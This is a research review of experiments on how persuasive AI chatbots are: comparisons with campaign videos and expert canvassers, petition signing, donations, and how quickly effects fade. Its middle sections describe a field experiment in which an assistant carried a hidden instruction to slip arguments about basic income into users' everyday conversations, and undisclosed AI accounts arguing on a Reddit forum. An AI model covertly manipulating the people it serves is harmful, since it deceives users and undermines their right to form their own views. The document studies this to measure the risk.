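Most campaigns reach far more voters through advertisements than through long conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* therefore compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 people from Prolific. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, the chatbots and the 30-to-60-second videos argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

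The chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video increased it by 13.5. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the changes in average ratings from the British contest.

The other issue was raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Chatbots arguing against the increase raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so Chen, Kalla and Le used a figure from an earlier study with a nearly identical design. In that study, the video raised opposition by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The immigration result is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk with a chatbot.

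Even there, the chatbots had more time to persuade people. They typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, more than a speaker can fit into a one-minute video. The experiment also used only one video on immigration, and another might have been more persuasive.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate from earlier research by Chen and others that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That research found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and campaign ads. A more persuasive model would lower the cost further, unless voters became less willing to chat.

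### Differences between models

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models with each other and included no human persuaders. The models argued against each participant's existing view on the same two issues. In half of the conversations they were given the fact-heavy instructions from the British experiments, and in the other half they were simply told to persuade.

| Model | Plain instructions | Fact-heavy instructions | Both |
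|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people on the model's side. Claude came first overall and Grok last, as in August. But Claude's lead depends on averaging the two sets of instructions, because GPT-5 with plain instructions did as well as Claude with fact-heavy ones. The differences between models ranked next to each other are also small compared with the uncertainty. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok is about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4, while its 2-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

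All four models moved more people when they argued for the two policies than when they argued against them. This does not show that the models are better at making liberal arguments, because participants' existing opinions determined which side the model took. Conservatives on these issues may have been easier to persuade, or the Prolific participants may have been unusual.

The fact-heavy instructions nearly halved GPT-5's effect, although they had been the most effective in Britain. GPT-4.1 also did worse with them in August, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1. A campaign therefore can't assume that instructions tested on one model will work with another.

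Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5 mini compare small batches of conversations and suggest what might explain the differences in persuasion. This produced ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on how strongly each strategy appeared. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. Each extra point on that rating was associated with an additional 0.38 points of change on the five-point opinion scale. GPT-5 made such suggestions especially often under plain instructions. Directly rebutting the participant and admitting uncertainty were both associated with less persuasion.

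These associations are weak evidence about what works, because the user's reaction may determine the chatbot's strategy. A chatbot may suggest phoning a politician because the user is already persuaded, and it may keep rebutting a user because they still disagree.

Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. This may not contradict the British finding about claims, because the two studies measured different things. A conversation with 12 claims might get the same 1-to-5 rating for prominence of evidence as one with 37, and a model can make many factual claims without naming a source. The drop in GPT-5's performance is firmer evidence that asking for more facts does not always help, because the instructions were randomly assigned.

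### People and settings the studies did not cover

The human persuaders and their listeners were strangers who typed messages to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to relationships where some trust already exists, such as a friend texting about an election or a doctor messaging a patient. They also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, whose work depends more on winning people over than competitive debating does.

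The listeners were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, but people who would never volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently. The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept them from using AI, but a real sales or campaign team could have pasted in prepared answers and reduced the AI's speed advantage.

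Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the experimental results but ranks AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than the experiments do, including building relationships, holding mass attention and shaping what whole groups take for granted. Professional persuaders clearly do more than win 14-minute typed conversations. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of large real-world effects than to the experiments. This scarcity is an impression rather than a measurement, and large effects could be scarce because few people have yet used AI in these broader ways.

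Spoken conversation could change the result most, because AI's lead came from producing text quickly. Someone who speaks at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute conversation says about 1,050 words, over three times as many as the debaters typed. AI would have to speak at about the same pace to be understood, so it would lose most of its advantage in volume. People's voice and manner might also make them more persuasive. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and that attentive, nonjudgmental listening on video calls did not add to persuasion.

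## Whether changed opinions lead to action and how long they last

A campaign gains from a change of opinion only if people then vote, sign, donate or buy. Most of the experiments that compared models, instructions and human persuaders measured only opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also counted signatures on real petitions. Other researchers have returned to participants months later to measure how much of the change remained.

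### Signing a real petition

The petition study consisted of two experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Each person was assigned one of eight petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Save the Children and the Electoral Reform Society. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

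Anyone who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed every step. Talking with the persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike points on an opinion scale, these figures are shares of people, so for every 100 people who talked with the model, about 13 more signed in the first experiment and 20 more in the second than would have otherwise.

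The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and new instructions aimed at getting people to act. The new instructions can't be the whole reason for the larger effect, because the fact-heavy instructions used in both experiments raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

The models also persuaded people to give money. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with the persuasive model gave 8p more on average. When given the chance to switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, they were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation. The effect on effort was weaker. Participants could click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click, and the conversation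 added only 2.3 clicks. When the child poverty petition is excluded, that difference could be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that their effects were often similar to or larger than those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, though the earlier experiments varied widely. Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants could do it immediately after the chat. Many of the petitions were for things that plenty of people already favour, such as protecting trees. A model might do worse with a cause that has few sympathisers, or with a more demanding request such as joining a march.

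### Changing opinions and prompting action

The petition study found no sign that the best ways to change people's opinions were also the best ways to get them to act. If they were, researchers could keep using opinion surveys to compare persuaders. For each of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the increase in support for the petition and the increase in signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 would mean that the effects were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Across the eight sets of instructions in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Either correlation could be due to chance.

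These correlations compare groups, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With 15 groups, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight groups the range is wider. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate link.

The results for factual information are firmer, because the software assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for various other instructions. Both kinds of instruction had about the same effect on signing. Groups that reported learning more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no more likely to sign (−0.15).

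The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act, with about 1,000 participants each.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Added signatures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
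| Emotion, identity, regret, or proof that one person's action matters | Use one of these four approaches | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Present new evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best for raising support for a petition and the worst for getting signatures, though it still increased them. The best strategy added only about one and a half times as many signatures as the worst, while the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain less from perfecting its model's technique than from getting more people to talk with the model.

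The planning strategy might matter more in other settings. Psychologists developed it to help people follow through on intentions later, but in this study the form was one click away. Reminding people to vote in an election the following week would be a better test.

Changes in belief also didn't always carry over into action in experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could move belief substantially in either direction. However, arguing for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing against it had a large positive effect.

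### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

One explanation is that changes of opinion and new signatures came mostly from different people. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by their initial views, they found that the models had changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition and had increased signing mainly among those who did. A further check suggested that the smaller change in supporters' opinions was not due to their having less room to move up the seven-point scale. The researchers had not planned the comparison by initial views in advance, so it needs repeating.

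A hypothetical example shows how a split between opinion and action can mislead. A group wants to close a street to cars, and 60 of the 100 residents agree, but only 15 of them would sign a petition. One chatbot explains the evidence on air pollution and wins over eight opponents, none of whom cares enough to sign. Support rises to 68, and signatures stay at 15. Another chatbot talks to existing supporters about signing today, and 20 more do. Signatures rise to 35, but support stays at 60, so an opinion survey would show no effect from the second chatbot.

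Most findings on what makes a model persuasive come from surveys of this kind, including the advantage of instructing it to use many facts and the link between claim density and persuasion. They apply best where a changed opinion is enough, as with a regular voter choosing between two candidates. They are a poor guide to turnout, fundraising or protest, which depend on getting sympathisers to act.

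The covert assistant in the eight-week field experiment had only a small effect on users' opinions, but it always argued against the user's own position. The experiment therefore does not show whether such an assistant could prompt users to act on views they already hold.

### Professional fundraisers against a model

AI's lead over human experts in changing opinions seems to come from the amount of information it provides, so the lead might have disappeared when the goal was action. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the last experiment of their contest, with 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK. They chose a cause the firm knew well, Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of about £36.50 each.

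Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers had the same pay and prizes as in the contest over opinions. The model was instructed to use one strategy from the petition study, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

| Persuader | Participants | Extra donation compared with the control group | Plausible range |
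|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

Claude raised over three times as much as the canvassers did. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

This result limits what we can conclude about information from the petition study. Claude succeeded with facts, but they were about the effect of giving rather than child poverty in general. The experiment tested no other strategy, so it can't show whether these facts were the reason for Claude's success. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The biggest gap was in helping them make a concrete plan, which was not the strategy Claude was instructed to use. Claude may have done this anyway, or participants who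 felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything.

The experiment had no version of Claude slowed to human speed, so the canvassers may have lost for the same reason as the debaters. They were also typing to strangers about a £1 bonus that the researchers had just provided. That differs from the task canvassers practise, which is asking someone on a doorstep for a monthly payment from their own bank account.

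### How much is left months later

The follow-up surveys all found that effects shrank considerably.

| Experiment | Persuader | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 1 month | 100% | 36% to 42% of it |
| Contest with experts, opinions | AI | typically 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Contest with experts, opinions | People | typically 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |
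| Donations to Save the Children | AI | about 4.5 months | 21.3p | not detectable |
| Donations to Save the Children | Canvassers | about 4.5 months | 6.6p | not detectable |

There are two percentages for the 2025 experiments because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the remaining effect in two rounds of conversations with GPT-4o. The contest with experts had a longer follow-up, in September 2026. Of the 4,055 people in its opinion studies, 2,782 rated the issues again five to ten months after their conversations. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the plausible range for this remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points.

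Much of the opinion change people report straight after a chat seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts a long time. In the follow-up, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months. If it had shrunk by the same proportion each month, 83% would have been left after the first month, about twice what the 2025 experiments found. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

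Some participants may have raised their ratings out of politeness or to please the researchers. Those increases would soon disappear, so some of the early loss may not be forgetting. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness cannot explain an effect that lasts for months, so at least the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect a real change of mind.

The follow-up gave no sign that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. They might have, because AI's speed leaves listeners less time to think, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. AI kept 14% of its effect and human persuaders kept 5%, although the human figure is so uncertain that the true shares could be equal. AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

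In the donation follow-up, participants received a new £1 and decided again how much to give, without another conversation. This was a harder test than remembering an argument. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, though the charity still had the money from the first.

### One conversation or many

Decay therefore matters less when people can act immediately. A shopper who buys a laptop at the end of a chat has still paid for it, even if their enthusiasm is gone within a month, and a signature stays on a petition. The petition's organisers also get an email address and permission to use it, so they can contact the signer again. For a vote, much depends on when the conversation happens. Going by these results, a conversation ten months before an election would keep about a seventh of its effect by election day. One in the last week would probably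 keep much more, although no follow-up measured opinions after only a week.

A persuader could also offset decay by talking to people repeatedly. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect is left a month later. Someone who talks with the model every month would be 10 points above their starting view after the first conversation and 14 after the second. Eventually they would move between about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. The persuader would have to continue the monthly conversations all year to maintain this effect.

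This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. Later ones could persuade less, because the person has already heard the best arguments, or more, because repetition makes arguments easier to remember. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Repetition did not help much in the eight-week field experiment, the closest test so far, where the covert assistant had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. But that assistant argued only when the subject came up naturally, so its users did not have a series of full persuasive conversations.

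## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In the experiments on opinions, petitions and donations, researchers paid people to talk with a persuader. Outside experiments, a persuader has to find willing listeners or wait for people to bring up the subject.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as a process with two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this account to chatbots. In its simplest form:

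average effect on everyone = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Survey experiments measure how much a chatbot persuades people who talk with it, and they ensure that nearly all participants do. Chen and colleagues tried to find out what share of people would talk with one outside that setting. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. One campaign, which cost about $200, led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second campaign offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages.

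Including the ads and payments, each conversation cost $2.64 to $3.68. Chen and colleagues assumed that every 100 conversations would win five lasting supporters, the rate they measured in their survey experiment five weeks after the chat. This gives a cost of $53 to $74 per vote, or $48 if a campaign recruits people through Prolific, compared with $100 for YouTube video ads.

In this comparison, Chen and colleagues counted the chatbot's full effect from the survey experiment but only 1% of the video's, because people watch ads less attentively at home. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they had asked how much of the video's effect would survive. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per vote and make the chatbot far more expensive than the video. The chatbot would probably lose some of its effect too, since people who came from Meta's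 ads engaged less in their chats than people on Prolific did.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that models have since become better at persuading people once they engage. Better arguments still have no effect on people who scroll past the invitation.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

An AI company doesn't need ads to get people to talk to its chatbot, because they already use it every day. It could instruct the chatbot to promote a cause. Clumsy attempts are easy to spot, as in May 2025, when xAI's Grok inserted claims about South Africa into conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version, which they call stealth persuasion.

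The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and those who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the platform for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.

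Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- **Covert:** for 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income.
- **Overt:** 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.
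- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant and then chatted about autumn.

Basic income seemed a favourable subject for persuasion because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and taxes. The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for such conversations, mention basic income as one idea under discussion and add a sentence or two for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. A second model checked each addition, and if a closing paragraph about basic income seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

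The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation. The plausible range for the covert effect is zero to 0.069, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from no effect. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

### How rarely the subject came up

Velez and colleagues had expected the assistant to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the covert group. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups saw these changes. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which basic income came up. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

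Even with this help, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Arguing for basic income was also easier for the assistant than arguing against it. People in the covert group who heard arguments in favour averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those who heard arguments against. The arguments against often began by listing the policy's benefits.

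The assistant would have had fewer opportunities to persuade users on other political subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. At ten conversations a week, the average user would bring up abortion about once every five years. Elections and voting also came up rarely, in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

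Shopping is different because the customer brings up the subject. Everyone in the e-book experiment had asked the assistant for help choosing a book, so it could promote its sponsors in every conversation. The limit Velez and colleagues found therefore protects people much better from covert political persuasion than from a biased shopping assistant.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

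Velez and colleagues checked whether rarity was the whole explanation by dividing the average effect by the share of people reached. If it were, the people the covert assistant argued with would have moved about as much as those in the overt group. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who saw the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side.

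effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The researchers report 0.068, using unrounded figures. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, because it applies to people who receive a treatment when assigned to it. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone the assistant never argued with.

If the people reached had moved by the full 0.36, the covert group's average would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Failing to reach people therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weak persuasion of those who were reached cut the remainder by about four-fifths. The estimate of 0.068 is uncertain, but even the top of its plausible range, 0.136, is well below 0.36.

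Two other tests suggest that the covert assistant's weak effect was not due to a poor model or poor instructions. In a separate experiment on Prolific, one persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In a trial before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave the platform's assistant a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health and paid participants to discuss the subject. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant.

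| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Hidden instruction, with participants paid to discuss social media | 0.17 |
| Covert assistant, people reached who had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert assistant, everyone reached | 0.068 |
| Covert assistant, whole group | 0.034 |

Timing may explain part of the difference. The overt group answered the survey straight after their conversation, while some people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. With a window of seven days, it fell to 0.087. These people were not a random sample, but the pattern fits other researchers' finding that effects fade rapidly after a single conversation.

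The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. An assistant limited to two sentences can't present the long series of facts that made models persuasive in Britain, or answer an objection.

Velez and colleagues found no sign that people were more persuaded when they heard more of these short arguments. They used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would offer. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because even if the effect had risen in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little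 to detect in groups of this size.

The direction of the argument may matter more. Opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations with the covert assistant, about a quarter of the 0.22 they moved in the overt conversation. Supporters moved by 0.022 with the covert assistant, about a twentieth of the 0.42 they moved in the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and the covert figures are imprecise. But the comparison suggests that covert persuasion could come closer to matching the effect of overt persuasion when the arguments fit easily into ordinary conversation.

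### What the users noticed

Users noticed the covert assistant's bias slightly. Compared with the control group, they were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 more likely to find it biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Their stated trust did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as other users, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue.

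A company whose chatbot argued more openly would persuade more people but also be easier to catch. When asked how much the chat tried to persuade them, participants in the overt group gave ratings 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group, who had chatted about autumn. Users might also like open persuasion less. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income and generated replies to them under the overt instruction. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the covert reply higher than the overt one in 67% of cases. Training a chatbot to please its users could therefore work against instructions to promote a cause openly.

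Velez and colleagues say a real company might have less success than they did, because they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to talk and added features that encouraged economic topics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. They deliberately kept the assistant restrained and changed only its instructions, while a company could train the model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. The company's users might have used the assistant for years, and they wouldn't have signed a consent form warning them about persuasive information.

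### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The control group's assistant was not told to persuade, but ordinary assistants use persuasive techniques anyway. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions were based on 40 popular Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and explanations of everyday puzzles. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

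The study found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it examined that were written without an instruction to persuade. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of replies. Someone who asks for advice usually wants reasons, and a reply that gives them would count as a logical appeal. The list of techniques also includes encouragement, so a chatbot could hardly give kind or useful advice without using one of them. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% contained at least one technique.

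Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% of all replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much reassurance could validate harmful beliefs. When the researchers told the models to persuade, the models used framing (presenting facts from a chosen angle) more often, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. An outside auditor could look for such a shift in a chatbot suspected of having a hidden goal.

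Because the users were simulated, the audit measured the use of persuasion techniques, not their effect on people's views. These techniques also shift public opinion only if they push many people in the same direction. A model that gives one user good reasons to change jobs and another good reasons to stay has influenced both, but it has not promoted a cause. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of making an assistant promote a cause when it probably already used many of these techniques.

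### How people judge a campaign's chatbot

A political campaign usually has no chatbot that people already use, so it has to approach people directly. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to start a conversation. The descriptions varied at random in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it used a person or an AI chatbot.

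The table shows how much each change raised or lowered average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a person, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (could be chance) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (both could be chance) |
| Threat to one's freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
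| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People disliked the chatbot but were no less willing to talk with it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already too low to fall much further, since most groups averaged below the midpoint. That can't fully explain the result, because an intention to persuade lowered willingness in Britain. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so it might reach some people who would not talk to a canvasser.

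A campaign that counted only replies could therefore miss the damage to its reputation. The damage may be smaller in practice, because participants only read a description, the issue was important to them and the campaign was always on the opposing side. Stated willingness to reply also doesn't reliably predict how many people would. The averages of 3.6 and 3.8 out of 7 suggest mild reluctance, but fewer than 1 in 100 people sent even two messages in response to Chen and colleagues' paid invitation.

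### A forum where people ask for arguments

Hiding the use of AI avoids these reactions until someone finds out. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, after checking each reply for harmful content.

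On this forum, the person who started a discussion can award a "delta" to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or nearly 8 per 100. According to Live Science, the researchers wrote in their draft that the replies were three to six times as persuasive as human comments.

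After the experiment, the researchers told the forum's moderators, who condemned it as psychological manipulation. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), banned the accounts and began legal proceedings. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers abandoned the study.

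The objection was mainly about consent. Forum members had agreed to hear arguments from people, not AI, and the forum's rules required anyone using AI to disclose it. The accounts deceived readers about who was making the arguments, even if every argument was sound.

One advantage of the experiment is that nobody paid the readers or told them to pay attention. But they had asked for counterarguments, so they were almost as likely to read them as people in a survey. A delta is also a looser measure of persuasion than a change in ratings against a control group, because people can award one for a good challenge without changing sides. The comparison with human comments could make the AI look better than it was if many of those comments were casual remarks. The result shows that AI can persuade people outside a survey when they want to hear arguments, but it doesn't show how often AI would persuade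 other people.

### Is real-world influence missing?

Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. The field experiment only partly supports this. The covert assistant had its users' attention but still had little effect on those it reached, because it could not make a full argument without revealing its purpose.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all. Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass by text message before the American midterm elections in November 2026. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted. Even if each worked as well as the overt conversation about basic income,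 which moved support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain only four to seven votes.

Tadepalli also points out that Republican groups paid for about 90% of AI-generated election ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers couldn't argue with the ads and many other things affect an election. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. However, these operations used older models, and OpenAI could report only those it had caught.

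Poor detection could also hide successful persuasion. No one on the Reddit forum flagged the AI accounts during the experiment, according to Dataconomy (2025). Small effects are even harder to detect. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and 2,566 survey responses to find a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to show up in polls that miss by four points. The lack of visible influence is therefore good evidence against effects as large as those found in survey experiments, but not against small ones. Velez and colleagues note that auditors have an easier task than pollsters, because auditors can send a chatbot the same questions over time and compare its answers.

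*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of the large persuasion experiments, estimates that political advertising moves less than one percentage point of votes, which can still decide a close election. Suppose half of all voters used a chatbot that favoured one candidate, and 1 in 100 of those users switched to that candidate from the opponent. Half a percent of the electorate would have switched, changing the margin between the candidates by one point. The field experiment's estimate for a hypothetical ballot was also about 1 point, but its plausible range ran from −1.6 to 3.7, and the assistant was arguing about a policy on which few people had firm views.

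Growing use of chatbots will create more opportunities for covert persuasion, but this alone would not bring its average effect close to that of overt persuasion. If the assistant in the field experiment had reached everyone in its group with arguments of the same strength, the average effect would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the overt effect. Larger effects would require longer conversations about politics. People who already raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most interested in the subject, and Velez and colleagues expect their views to be the hardest to change.

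Companion apps could provide those longer conversations. Their users come to talk, often about themselves, so conversations can be longer and more personal than those with an assistant used for practical tasks. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and feel attached to them, but add that maintaining such relationships would be expensive. The field experiment, in which people had used the assistant for about four weeks, provides only weak evidence that trust increases persuasion. People who trusted the platform before the treatment moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance.

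## What helps people resist AI persuasion

In the eight-week field experiment, many users avoided the hidden arguments only because basic income never came up. Users who do end up in a persuasive conversation can defend themselves by judging the claims on their own, reading a label or warning, asking their questions differently, or running software that monitors the conversation.

### Judging the claims unaided

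Listeners in the contest between AI and human experts could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The two measures therefore had 0.25% of their variation in common. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

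AI made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. At that pace, most people can only judge whether a claim sounds plausible, and an invented statistic usually does.

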